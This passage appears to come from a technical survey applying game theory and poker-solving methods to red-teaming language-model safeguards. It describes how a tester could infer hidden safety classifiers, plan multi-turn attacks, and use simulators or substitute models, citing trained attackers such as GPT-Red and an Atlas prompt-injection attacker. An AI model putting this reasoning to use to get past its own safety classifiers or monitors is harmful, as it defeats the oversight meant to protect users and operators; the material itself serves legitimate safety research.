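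Horák and colleagues reverse the roles, so the defender is the one who doesn't know which computers an attacker controls. Every combination is a separate state, and a network of 20 computers has 262,145 states. They replace the full belief with one probability for each computer and let the attacker choose the worst combination consistent with those probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the defender's value. In their network example, this sped up the calculation by orders of magnitude and reduced solution quality by less than 1%. A tester could similarly keep one probability for each safeguard, but would lose information about which safeguards tend to occur together. Even so, Hammar and Alpcan found only one method in the literature that reliably solved games of this kind, and only small ones.

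These games also require the uninformed player to have no private information. Red-teaming meets this requirement only if the operator already knows the attacker's goal. Otherwise each side has to reason about the other's beliefs. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) shows that the game's value is then concave in some directions and convex in others.

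An informed player must also consider what its actions reveal. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, identify this leakage of information as the main difficulty when players can see each other's moves over several rounds. In the two-classifier example, revealing the classifier before a single attempt raises the attacker's probability of success from 0.35 to 0.5375, so the operator should keep it secret.

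Sometimes, however, revealing the state is better than hiding it. In an example from *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), the informed player gets −p(1 − p) per round, where p is the probability the other player assigns to one of the states. At p = 1/2, the informed player loses a quarter of a point per round by hiding the state and nothing by revealing it. An operator could likewise benefit from revealing that a classifier is strict if attackers would then give up.

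### Suspecting one classifier

An attacker who suspects, but isn't sure, that the operator uses A can play a restricted Nash response, where p is the probability that the operator has to use A.

When p is below 3/8, the attacker's best strategy is still the 50/50 mixture, because an operator that is free to choose can use A less often to keep A's total probability at 3/8. At p = 1/4, for example, it uses A a sixth of the time. When p is above 3/8, A's total probability exceeds 3/8 even if the free operator always uses B, so the attacker always chooses *b*. It then succeeds with probability 0.6 if the suspicion is right and 0.2 if the operator is using B.

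The free operator knows what the attacker suspects, and this makes a large difference. Milec and colleagues point out that a restricted Nash response differs from a best response to a mixture of the suspected and equilibrium strategies. An attacker who best-responded to that mixture would add the suspicion to the 3/8 probability that A already has in equilibrium. Any suspicion of A would then push the total above 3/8, and the attacker would always choose *b*.

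### Which model fits real safeguards

The tester still faces a POMDP when automatic action against an account follows a fixed rule. If three blocked attempts always lead to a stricter threshold, the state must include the number of blocks so far. The tester has to move its probability from each state to the states that the rule could have produced, and then apply Bayes' rule.

Account closures also make probing less attractive. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a discount factor of γ is equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step. Suppose each unsuccessful attempt in the two-classifier example, including a probe, carries the same risk of closing the account. With three attempts, the probe is then worthwhile only if that risk is below about 6%.

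Account action becomes part of a game when the operator chooses it based on what they expect the tester to do next. An analyst adapts in this sense when they read a flagged conversation and tighten the safeguard the tester seems likely to try next. A tester who treated that analyst as a fixed rule could make the same mistake as the attacker who planned *a* and then *b*.

Retraining can fit either the fixed or the adaptive classifier model, depending on the timescale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trains together with several defender models. In each episode, the training program picks a defender and a task, and the attacker can query that defender repeatedly before submitting a final attempt. The defender earns a reward for resisting and for finishing its original task, and the attacker earns one for a valid success. Reinforcement learning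 then updates both.

The defender's parameters don't change within an episode, so the attacker can learn from its failures as it would against a fixed classifier. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that a series of queries, each informed by earlier results, succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and that the advantage grew with the number of queries. The two-classifier example has the same pattern, but the attacker in the experiment received more feedback than an outside tester normally would, including judges' scores and the probabilities the defender gave to its own words.

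Both sides change in response to each other across episodes, which makes the training a game. OpenAI has also used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2. A tester might treat a released model as fixed during a short test, but a strategy that worked on it could help train its replacement.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise trains a model continuously against an attacker that adapts. Liu and colleagues explain that both sides need to keep learning because, if either stays fixed, their training process no longer leads to an equilibrium and their safety guarantee no longer applies. Freezing the target makes the attacker's planning problem easier to solve, but even an exact solution applies only to that target.

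## Reducing sentences to a small set of moves

The cost of a search depends heavily on how many moves it considers at each turn. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, give a bound for games in which both players move on every turn. Suppose the program groups similar information sets until each player has at most L of them in a public state, and each player has |A| moves. A search D turns deep then contains at most

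L²(1 + |A|² + |A|⁴ + … + |A|^(2D))

positions. L² counts the ways to pair one player's information sets with the other's, and each turn multiplies the number of positions by |A|². The last term, L²|A|^(2D), is by far the largest.

With 10 information sets and 10 moves per player, that term is 10^6 at depth 2 and 10^8 at depth 3. With 20 moves per player, it rises to 6.4 × 10^9 at depth 3. Letting each player choose from four continuation strategies at the frontier multiplies the number of endpoints by 16. LAMIR, the program Kubíček and Lisý describe, groups information sets but not moves, so large sets of moves remain a bottleneck.

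Each message in a conversation is a move, and a 20-word message drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary could take 10^60 forms, though few would make sense. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) notes that conversations of limited length are finite games but have too many possible messages for an exhaustive search. Its experiments let players choose from only a few messages at each turn.

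### Short lists of bets

No-limit hold'em has a milder version of this problem. In the form that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010, players start with $20,000 and can bet in whole dollars. In the 2009 form, they started with $400. Both stacks were worth 200 big blinds, so the main change was a finer choice of bet sizes. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) finds that the number of information sets rose from 1.4 × 10^48 to 6.4 × 10^161. Johanson expects that a program with a $20,000 stack would gain little by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet.

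Poker programs therefore use action abstraction: they solve a smaller game with a short list of moves, such as folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. The opponent can still make bets that aren't on the list. The traditional solution is action translation, in which the program treats an unlisted bet as a listed one of similar size.

A player who relies on translation can lose chips when the listed sizes are far apart. Suppose the pot is 100 chips in the last betting round, and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one that loses to the other player's hand. A bluff of b chips wins 100 if the other player folds and loses b otherwise, so it breaks even if they fold with probability b/(100 + b). That probability is one third for a bet of 50 and one half for a bet of 100.

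A program that treats a bet of 75 as 100 folds half the time, so a bluff of 75 gains 12.5 chips on average. If the program treats the bet as 50, it folds too rarely, and an unbeatable hand wins 150 chips on average instead of 143. Choosing randomly between the two sizes can produce the right folding rate here, but if more betting followed, the program would still be using strategies designed for pots of the wrong size.

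In Lisý and Bowling's test of the program that didn't group hands, an attacker using unlisted bets won 2,403 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 90 for a best response limited to listed bets. Random translation reduced the attacker's winnings only to 1,981 ± 224. With only five of the 56 bet sizes (the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in), the attacker still won 1,849 against ordinary translation.

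### Solving again after an unlisted move

Nested solving replaces translation with a new search. In the method that Brown and Sandholm call inexpensive, the program responds to an unlisted bet as follows:

1. It builds a subgame that starts immediately after the bet. Later moves in this subgame can again come from a short list.
2. It adds a gadget whose fixed payoffs are estimates of what the opponent could have earned by playing as well as possible with listed moves.
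3. It solves the subgame, adds the solution to the blueprint, and plays from it.
4. It repeats the process if the opponent makes another unlisted bet.

The aim is to leave the opponent no better off than if it had kept to the list. This depends on the list already containing moves nearly as good as any others. Brown and Sandholm found that a few such moves are generally enough.

Unsafe re-solving can't start after an unlisted bet, because the blueprint never makes that bet and so gives no range for an opponent who does. It has to start one move earlier and recompute the responses to the listed bets too. If the first bet of the game is unlisted, it has to solve the whole game again.

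Brown and Sandholm tested nested solving in a version of flop hold'em with bets of half, three quarters and all of the pot. One player's blueprint left out the three-quarter bet. The table gives that player's exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Response to the unlisted bet | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Random translation | 1,465 |
| Re-solving gadget | 150.2 |
| Unsafe re-solving from one move earlier | 148.3 |
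| Max-margin gadget | 122.0 |
| Max-margin gadget, allowing for gifts | 119.1 |

Every form of search cut exploitability by about 90%. The later flop hold'em experiment with continuation portfolios showed that the new subgame doesn't have to extend to the end of the game. Brown and Sandholm developed these methods for their program Libratus, which used nested solving from the third betting round on. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading specialists by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands.

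A program can also choose a different list for each situation. *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) trained a network to propose up to three bet sizes for each public state, besides folding, calling and going all in. The network's reward was how much its list improved the result of counterfactual regret minimization over a standard list. The network doesn't see the players' ranges, because a list that changed with them in every round could prevent the solver from converging. The program beat a reimplementation of ReBeL that used a fixed list by 64 ± 11 and Slumbot by 84 ± 17, without taking longer to solve. So the choice of list can matter a good deal even in poker.

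Nested solving would help a red-team tester only when the target replied in a way the tester hadn't planned for. The tester could then search again from the actual transcript. Nested solving can't produce an input that is missing from the tester's own list, because it starts from a move that someone has already made. An operator planning its defences is more like the poker program, because attackers can send inputs that the operator didn't list.

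### Instructions as moves

One way to shorten the list is to have the attacker choose what kind of message to send and leave the wording to a language model. Belaire and colleagues split their attacker into two policies. The high-level policy chooses a guide, a short text describing the style of the next message, and the low-level policy writes the message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one version, the high-level policy chooses from ten templates and fills in the topic. In the other, it writes the guide itself, so its choices are again unlimited.

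Each level has its own value estimate. The high-level estimate, Q₁(s, g), is the expected long-term payoff of choosing guide g after conversation s:

Q₁(s, g) = E[r + γV₁(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the conversation after the next message and reply. V₁(s′) is the average of Q₁ over the guides the policy might choose next. The low-level estimate, Q₂, is for individual tokens. The high-level policy therefore makes five decisions in a five-message attack, although the attack may contain hundreds of tokens.

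A program could search ahead by branching on the ten templates and using V₁ to evaluate positions at the frontier. If it also sorted replies into five grades, as ADVERSA's judges do, each turn would have 50 outcomes and three turns would have 125,000. However, Q₁ averages over all the messages the low-level policy might write from the same guide.

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) turns a dialogue into an extensive-form game that existing solvers can use. A player's move is an instruction from a finite list, such as "use an assertive tone". A language model then writes the message, which the solver treats as a chance move. Another language model assigns the payoffs at the end. Both players see the messages but not each other's instructions, so the game has hidden information even when the players have no other private information.

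They tried this with scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating. The moves were days of the week, tones of voice and styles of argument, respectively. In 200 generated games of each kind, they compared players who followed counterfactual regret minimization with players who always received the uninformative instruction "any". The first column of results shows the average gain from switching to the solver's strategy when both players had been using "any". The second shows how much players could still gain by changing strategy when both already followed the solver:

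| Task | Gain from switching to the solver | Remaining gain from changing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The solver's strategies were close to equilibrium within the game it was given. The second column measures only what a player could gain by choosing differently from the same list of instructions, so it is comparable to the 90 units in Lisý and Bowling's test, not the 2,403. A player who thought of a new kind of argument might gain much more.

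An instruction also doesn't fully control the message. In the debate task, a separate model could identify the style the writer had been told to use in only 75 of 100 messages. Representing this variation makes the tree much larger. With four instructions, a six-message dialogue has 4,096 endings if each instruction gets one sample message, and 64 million if each gets five. Gemp and colleagues identify the cost of running language models as a major limitation.

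Gemp and colleagues also let the list of instructions grow. In the fruit game, their program started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", found an equilibrium, tried random new instructions against it and added the best one. Repeating this added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". Modicum's designers built a continuation portfolio in a similar way, but this program searches for a best response by sampling instructions, so it may miss the best one. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of such steps can never explore all of language.

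*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) considers an attacker and a defender who each use a fixed language model, and defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts where neither would do better with a different prompt. The paper leaves open when such a pair exists. In rock-paper-scissors, it wouldn't exist if each available prompt always made the model choose the same move.

### Grouping messages by wording or by effect

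Another approach is to generate many messages first and then sort them into groups. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, do this for a seven-player game in which two players secretly play werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion. Their program works in a cycle:

1. A language model plays against itself and proposes several different statements at each point in the discussion.
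2. An embedding model converts each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups statements with similar numbers.
3. Counterfactual regret minimization solves a game in which each group is one move.
4. The researchers train the language model to prefer statements from the groups that the solver favours, then use it to generate new statements and groups.

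In the first cycle, the werewolf's statements fell into three main groups: hiding its role, claiming a special role, and accidentally admitting to being a werewolf. The admissions later disappeared, and new groups emerged, such as defending the other werewolf. The finished program won more often than four earlier ones on both sides of the game. However, Xu and colleagues warn that a program with a perfect strategy for a limited set of statements could still be easy to exploit with a statement outside that set.

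Sentences with similar meanings can have different consequences. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, studied negotiations over books, hats and balls, where replacing "one" with "two" can greatly change the reward. They therefore grouped messages by what happened afterwards. Their model assigns each message to one of 50 types and has to predict the next message and the likely deal from the types alone, so differently worded offers can share a type and nearly identical sentences can have different ones.

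In 1,000 negotiations against a model that wrote word by word, the program with these types scored 6.75 on average, compared with 5.33 for the word-by-word model against itself. The types also help with planning. A program that samples ten messages may get ten versions of the same offer, and simulating the rest of the dialogue after each one would provide little information. Choosing ten types first makes the alternatives more likely to differ in substance.

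For red-teaming, grouping inputs by effect would require observing many responses, and the groups might not carry over to another target. Two inputs that always get the same response from one safety classifier may get different responses from a stricter one.

### Where the comparison with bets fails

Bets can be ordered by size, and the difference in size between two bets limits the error from treating one as the other. For example, if an opponent responds to a bet of 99 chips exactly as it would to 101, and nobody bets again, the results differ by at most two chips.

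Distances between sentences provide no such limit. Even if distance were measured by the classifier's own scores, inputs scoring 0.49 and 0.51 would be close together, but only the first would pass a threshold of 0.5. An outside tester can't see those scores and has to group inputs some other way, such as by the embeddings that Xu and colleagues use.

For a fixed target, inputs can be grouped with little loss if replacing them with others from the same group rarely changes the target's responses. Suppose the tester replaces every input in a conversation with a standard example from its group, and this changes the next response with probability at most η, whatever the state of the safeguards. Over D turns, all the responses stay the same with probability at least 1 − Dη. If success depends only on the responses, limiting the tester to the standard examples lowers its best chance of success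 by at most Dη. With η = 0.01 and three turns, the loss is at most three percentage points. But if a group contains inputs on both sides of a threshold, η can be 1, and the bound no longer gives a useful limit on the loss.

### What a short list can hide

If a list leaves out every input that would succeed, the search gives all its plans a value of zero, and searching deeper doesn't help. If inputs are grouped, the search can also undervalue one that would succeed because most of the others in its group fail.

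Grouping can even hide the fact that an input would reveal something about the safeguards. Suppose classifiers A and B are equally likely, the classifier stays the same, and one kind of input has two wordings with these invented probabilities of success:

| Wording | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, chosen at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A search that treats both wordings as one move uses only the last row. From that row, a failure appears to reveal nothing about the classifier, and two attempts appear to succeed with probability 0.75.

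A tester who distinguishes the wordings can do better. If the first wording fails, the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second wording succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance of success over both attempts is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91. The coarse search misses this plan even though both wordings belong to a group on its list and its average success rates are exact.

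Splitting the group in two would fix the problem, but the tester wouldn't know in advance which group to split. Splitting all ten of the tester's groups would multiply the largest term in Kubíček and Lisý's bound by eight at depth 3, even if the target's list of moves stayed the same.

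## Searching when the rules are unknown

A poker program starts with a complete description of the game, so it can list the legal moves in any position, calculate the probability of every deal, look up the payoffs and work out what each player has seen. Even Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm designed to search without listing everything the two players know in common, had the full rules of Fog of War chess.

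A red-team tester from outside the company has much less:

| What the search needs | In poker | In red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after each move | The rules and the deck | The tester doesn't know how the target will respond |
| Which hidden states exist | Every possible hand | The tester has no complete list of safeguards |
| What the other side observes | The bets, the shared cards and its own hand | The tester doesn't know which scores, logs and flags the operator sees |
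| What both sides know in common | Everything public | Neither side knows how much the other has worked out |

If the target is fixed, the tester still needs the first two rows but can ignore the last two, because the operator's beliefs don't affect the responses.

### A safeguard missing from the list

A belief can represent a tester's uncertainty about which classifier on a list is running, but it leaves out any safeguard that isn't on the list.

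Suppose the tester in the two-classifier example makes ten attempts of each kind, and all 20 fail because the target has a third safeguard that blocks every attempt. The tester has considered only A and B. The probability that one *a* and one *b* both fail is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 against A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 against B. After ten such pairs, Bayes' rule raises the tester's probability for B from 0.625 to 0.83, even though B isn't running.

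Under the tester's assumptions, 20 failures in a row had a probability of about 1 in 12,600. That is a reason to doubt the list, but Bayes' rule only compares the entries on it with one another.

The tester could add an entry called "something else" and give it a probability of 1%. But to update that probability, it must decide how often each attempt would fail if that entry were correct. The 20 failures raise the probability to 99% if it assumes that every attempt would fail, but lower it to about 0.01% if it assumes that half would. Even if the probability reaches 99%, the tester still doesn't know what to try next.

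### Games with unawareness

Economists and computer scientists have formally modeled players who don't know all the moves. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) introduces the approach with a two-move game. Player A can end the game, which gives each player 1 point, or let player B choose between two moves. B's obvious move gives A nothing and B 2 points, while the less obvious one gives A 2 points and B 3.

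In a Nash equilibrium of this game, A lets B choose because A expects B to make the less obvious move, and B makes it. But if A has never thought of that move, A expects to get nothing from continuing and ends the game.

Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game with a collection of games. One, the modeler's game, contains everything that can really happen and records which histories each player is aware of when it moves. The others describe what a player might believe the game to be. At each decision, the model specifies which of these games the player thinks it is playing and which information set it thinks it has reached.

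Each player then has a separate strategy for every game it might believe in. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response within the game the player believes in. A player who discovers a new move counts as a different player from then on, because it couldn't have planned for a discovery it didn't expect. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists. They combine all the games into one ordinary game, in which an opening chance move selects the game to play, and show that its Nash equilibria match the generalized ones.

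Even when both players know every move, the outcome can change if one doubts that the other does. Suppose A thinks B is unaware of the less obvious move with probability p. If an aware B would make that move, A expects 2(1 − p) points from continuing and gets 1 from ending the game. A therefore ends the game if p is above one half, and both players get 1 point instead of 2 for A and 3 for B.

Either side of a red-teaming test can be unaware of moves available to the other. A user who had never heard of Fable 5's invisible safeguard would have been unaware of one of the operator's moves, and an operator may never have thought of some kinds of input. Using a move can also reveal it. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of investors whose trades alert others to a new strategy. Similarly, an attacker's new kind of input goes into the operator's logs, and the operator can plan for it afterwards.

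A player may also suspect that a move exists without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent the suspected move as a virtual move, and the player uses its best guess about what would follow. In the two-move game, suppose A suspects that B has an unknown move worth more than 2 points to B and v points to A. A should continue if v is greater than 1.

Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program that stops searching and evaluates the board. The comparison fits a tester facing an unknown safeguard, except that a chess program can base its evaluation on many finished games, while the tester has to invent v. Writing the modeler's game also requires knowing every safeguard, so the framework would help a developer analyse a finished test more than it would help an outsider plan one.

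### LAMIR

A program that doesn't have the rules can try to learn them by playing. MuZero did this for chess, Go and Atari games, where it searched with a model it had learned from experience. LAMIR, the program by Kubíček and Lisý, extends the approach to games with hidden information. Its training has five parts, which run together:

1. The program plays against itself in a simulator, which records both players' information sets, their legal moves and the points scored.
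2. Representation networks simplify each public state. One network produces up to L typical information sets for each player, and another matches every real information set to one of them. In hold'em, the 1,326 possible hands would become L groups.
3. A dynamics network takes one typical information set for each player and the moves they choose. It predicts their next information sets, the points scored and whether the game is over. The program can feed these predictions back in to look further ahead.
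4. A legal-action network predicts which moves are available to a player.
5. Another network learns a blueprint by Regularized Nash Dynamics, the training method SePoT uses. As in SePoT, the program also learns variations on the blueprint, ten for each player, and estimates values for all 100 ways of pairing them.

The designer has to choose what makes two information sets similar. Kubíček and Lisý tried grouping them by the legal moves, by what the blueprint would do, by the player's earlier moves, and by combinations of these.

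When LAMIR plays a real game, it no longer has the simulator. On each turn it does the following:

1. It uses the dynamics and legal-action networks to build a small tree, starting from all the typical information sets in the current public state.
2. At the frontier, each player chooses one of its ten variations, and the value network supplies the result.
3. It solves this tree with 1,000 rounds of a variant of counterfactual regret minimization.
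4. It matches its real information set to a typical one and draws its move from the strategy found there.
5. On the next turn, it adds the re-solving gadget, using values from the previous search as the limits.

### How well LAMIR plays

Kubíček and Lisý first measured exploitability in two small games. In their version of Goofspiel, each player has one card of each value and bids for prizes that appear in order from highest to lowest. With five cards, the largest public state has 30 information sets per player. In Oshi-Zumo, players secretly bid coins to push a wrestler towards the opponent's edge of the board, and the largest public state has 625.

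With enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than a Regularized Nash Dynamics network that had trained for the same number of games. When it could keep all 30 Goofspiel information sets separate, it reproduced the game's structure exactly, and most of the remaining exploitability came from small errors in the predicted points. In Oshi-Zumo, when the program grouped information sets by legal moves, five groups were enough to capture the strategy. But in five-card Goofspiel, grouping them only by what the blueprint would do made LAMIR more exploitable than the network without search.

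The larger tests used Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards. Some public states in these games are consistent with more than 10^18 hidden states, so a program can't list them. LAMIR used 20 groups per player and trained on three million games. The table shows its win rate against Regularized Nash Dynamics without search:

| Grouping | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By legal moves | 54.47 ± 0.25% | 60.68 ± 0.34% | 80.49 ± 0.26% |
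| By the blueprint's strategy | 61.60 ± 0.29% | 58.33 ± 0.27% | 61.80 ± 0.36% |

SePoT, which has the real rules but searches only when the list of histories is short enough, won 52% of its 13-card games against the same kind of opponent. So a program may gain more from searching on every turn with a rough learned model than from searching rarely with the exact rules.

The intervals in the table are about as wide as luck alone would produce over 100,000 games, so they seem to leave out differences between training runs. LAMIR had only three runs for each entry. The jump to 80% with 15 cards appears for only one of the two groupings and may partly reflect which runs happened to go well.

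LAMIR searched only one turn ahead in all these tests. With 20 groups, 15 cards and 10 variations per player, even a one-turn search can have up to 20² × 15² × 10² = 9 million endpoints.

### Learning without seeing the other side

LAMIR needs training records that show both players' information. For red-teaming, a developer could supply these by logging the attacker's inputs together with the classifier's scores, the threshold and any flags on the account. An outside tester could record only the attacker's side.

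*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) argues that a program in this position can't learn the rules at all, because it can't separate them from the opponent's strategy. In the two-classifier example, suppose the operator redraws the classifier before every attempt and uses A with probability 3/8. The tester finds that *a* and *b* each succeed 35% of the time. This result fits both a target with a single classifier that lets through 35% of everything and a target with two classifiers that have different weaknesses. If the operator with two classifiers starts to use A every time, the success rate falls to 10% for *a* and rises to 60% for *b*, and the tester can't predict this from its data.

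They demonstrated the problem using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any result involving Paper counts double. A model given both players' moves learned the payoffs perfectly, but a model given only one player's moves became less accurate as training went on.

A tester with a fixed target may not need to separate the two. It learns how this target responds under the operator's current choices, which is enough to plan a short test. The learned model becomes unreliable once the operator changes those choices.

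Code world models offer a way to measure how much losing the other side's information hurts performance. In this approach, a language model writes a game's rules as a program, and an ordinary search algorithm uses the program to play. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model a written description of each game and records of five complete games. The records included the hidden information in "open deck" learning, but only what one player saw and did in "closed deck" learning.

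The language model also wrote a function that guesses the hidden events behind a player's observations. The table shows how often the guesses were consistent with what the player saw in new games:

| Game | Open deck | Closed deck |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 100% | 97% |
| Quadranto (invented for the test) | 99% | 95% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 67% |
| Gin rummy | 54% | 10% |

Closed-deck learning did well in simple games and badly in games with complicated rules. It still beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote the code, when that model chose moves directly.

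These results probably overstate how well an outside tester would do. Both versions received the rules in words, but an outside tester has no written account of the target's safeguards. A guess that fits the target's replies may also be wrong. If the hidden state were a classifier's threshold, many thresholds could explain the same replies.

### Chance and forgetting

LAMIR assumes a game without chance events. Language models usually sample each word from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. LAMIR's dynamics network predicts a single next position, so it can't represent both outcomes.

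Kubíček and Lisý got LAMIR to play Leduc hold'em only by using the real rules to deal the cards. It then did better than the network without search, even when it had to fit six information sets into five groups. A tester has no such rules for generating the target's replies. It could treat each reply as a move the defender chooses, but it would then be planning against a target that always gives the reply least helpful to the tester.

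NashDreamer uses a model that includes chance. It learns the model from real games, then trains its strategy on imagined ones. In a version of tic-tac-toe where players can't see each other's marks, it matched the final exploitability of ordinary Regularized Nash Dynamics with about a quarter as many real moves. In Leduc hold'em, however, NashDreamer with its standard settings did worse than training without a model, because its model failed to learn which cards had been dealt. Adjusting the settings helped, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

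Holeček and Lisý prove that the training objective can favour a model that ignores the outcomes of chance events. They expect this to do the most harm when a chance event has many distinct outcomes that affect what a player should do. A language model's reply is a chance event of this kind.

Grouping information sets can also lose information the player had, if the program merges two situations that arose from different earlier moves. Counterfactual regret minimization is guaranteed to approach equilibrium only when players forget nothing, except in some special cases. One of these cases covers LAMIR if each new public observation depends only on earlier public information and the moves both players have just made. Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo meet this condition, but Battleships, Stratego and Fog of War chess don't.

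Red-teaming wouldn't meet that condition either if a block depended on a threshold the operator set before the conversation began. LAMIR might still find good strategies, but without that guarantee.

### Levels of access to the target

How much of this a tester can use depends on its access:

| Access | What the tester can do | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | Start from any position and see the hidden state | A complete model, including what the operator observes |
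| Resettable target | Repeat a conversation from the start as often as it likes | How often each input gets each response |
| One-way conversation | Send each input once, with no way back | An updated belief about safeguards it has already listed |
| Substitute model | Run unlimited tests on a similar system | How the substitute responds |

Researchers have studied similar differences in how a program can learn about a game. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) assumes the program can query any position directly. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) assumes only that the program can play the game repeatedly from the beginning, without knowing the probabilities of chance events.

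Zhang and Sandholm's method keeps a partial copy of the game tree and gives every unexplored branch a lowest and a highest possible payoff. It then calculates how much each player could gain by changing strategy if the unexplored branches were as favorable as possible to that player. If these potential gains are small, the strategies are close to equilibrium whatever those branches contain. After t games, the bound on the gains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method can do better in general.

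A red-team tester couldn't use the whole method, which requires control of both players, a list of legal moves at each position and correct limits on the payoffs. But part of it shows how much a resettable target can reveal. Suppose the tester sends one input t times and sorts the responses into m kinds. If the target stays the same, the margin of error on the input's average payoff, as a share of the payoff range, is

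√[(m ln 2 + 2 ln t) / 2t].

If the tester records only whether the target answered, m is 2, and 1,000 repeats give a margin of about 9 percentage points. Ten thousand repeats reduce it to about 3. If the tester distinguishes 1,000 different replies, the margin after 1,000 repeats is 59 points. This wider margin is another reason to group replies, though grouping can hide useful differences.

A reset may also be incomplete, since the operator's logs and any flag on the account can remain. The repeated trials would then test a slowly changing target.

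### An attacker with a simulator

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker with something close to the first level of access. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, and prompt injection means placing instructions for the agent in material it reads. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. While reasoning, it can send a candidate attack to a simulator, which simulates the target's behavior and returns a full record of the target's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the attack several times before choosing a final version.

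This resembles search because the attacker considers the consequences of a move before making it. But the simulator plays out the target's response, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate the value of an unfinished position. The attacker also uses its own reasoning to choose what to try next, and the published description includes no game tree or equilibrium calculation.

OpenAI hides the target's reasoning from outside users and expects its own attacker to benefit from seeing it. The attacker would learn much less about why an attempt failed from a pass or fail result. OpenAI also trains new versions of the agent against the attacks it finds. It can update its simulator whenever the agent changes, while an outsider's model would gradually become outdated.

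### Substitute models

An outsider could build a substitute for the target from a publicly available language model and their own classifier. They could then run the search as many times as they liked without using up attempts on the real target. The results would apply to the real target only as far as the two systems behaved alike.

Suppose that after any conversation, the substitute and the target can be made to give the same response except with probability ε. As with grouped inputs, the differences add up from turn to turn, so over H turns any plan's chance of success differs between the two systems by at most Hε. If the plan that works best on the substitute is used on the target, its chance of success is therefore at most 2Hε below that of the best plan for the target. With ε = 0.05 and three turns, the gap is at most 30 percentage points.

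The tester doesn't know ε and would have to estimate it by comparing the two systems. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how such a comparison can mislead. The experiment used a board game with a tie-break rule that decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A model of the game that lacked this rule could pass every test on a sample of random games. It also agreed with the real game on more than 98% of the positions the search visited. Yet a program that searched with it won 40.4% of its games, counting each draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% for a program with the full rules.

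The expected harm from an omitted rule is

C × (1 − r)^N,

where C is how much the omission lowers the win rate, r is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the check. For red-teaming, imagine a safeguard that one ordinary conversation in 1,000 would trigger. A check of 1,000 ordinary conversations would miss it 37% of the time, and an attacker's conversations might trigger it far more often.

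More examples didn't solve the problem. The language models in the experiment wrote down the rules they had received but never worked out the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it.

Errors about what a player can see are even harder to detect. Aguilar Martín tested a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden marks and left the hiding rule out of the description. The resulting model predicted the effect of every move correctly, but it correctly predicted what a player would see only 2% of the time. Similarly, a substitute could reproduce a target's replies but be wrong about what the operator observes.

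In another game, a model with a faulty belief function passed 8,156 checks without an error and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the check with one played by a competent player exposed the fault. A tester should therefore compare the substitute with the real target on the plans the search recommends, though this uses up real attempts.

### Errors that grow with depth

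A search that looks several turns ahead feeds the model's predictions back into the model. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) distinguishes the error caused by the model's own imperfection from the error caused by its inputs, which are slightly wrong after the first step.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how fast the errors can grow. Let ε be the largest error in predicting one step from a correct starting point. Let K be the most by which a step can multiply the distance between two nearby states (its Lipschitz constant). The error after H steps is then at most

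ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)).

For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Steps | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
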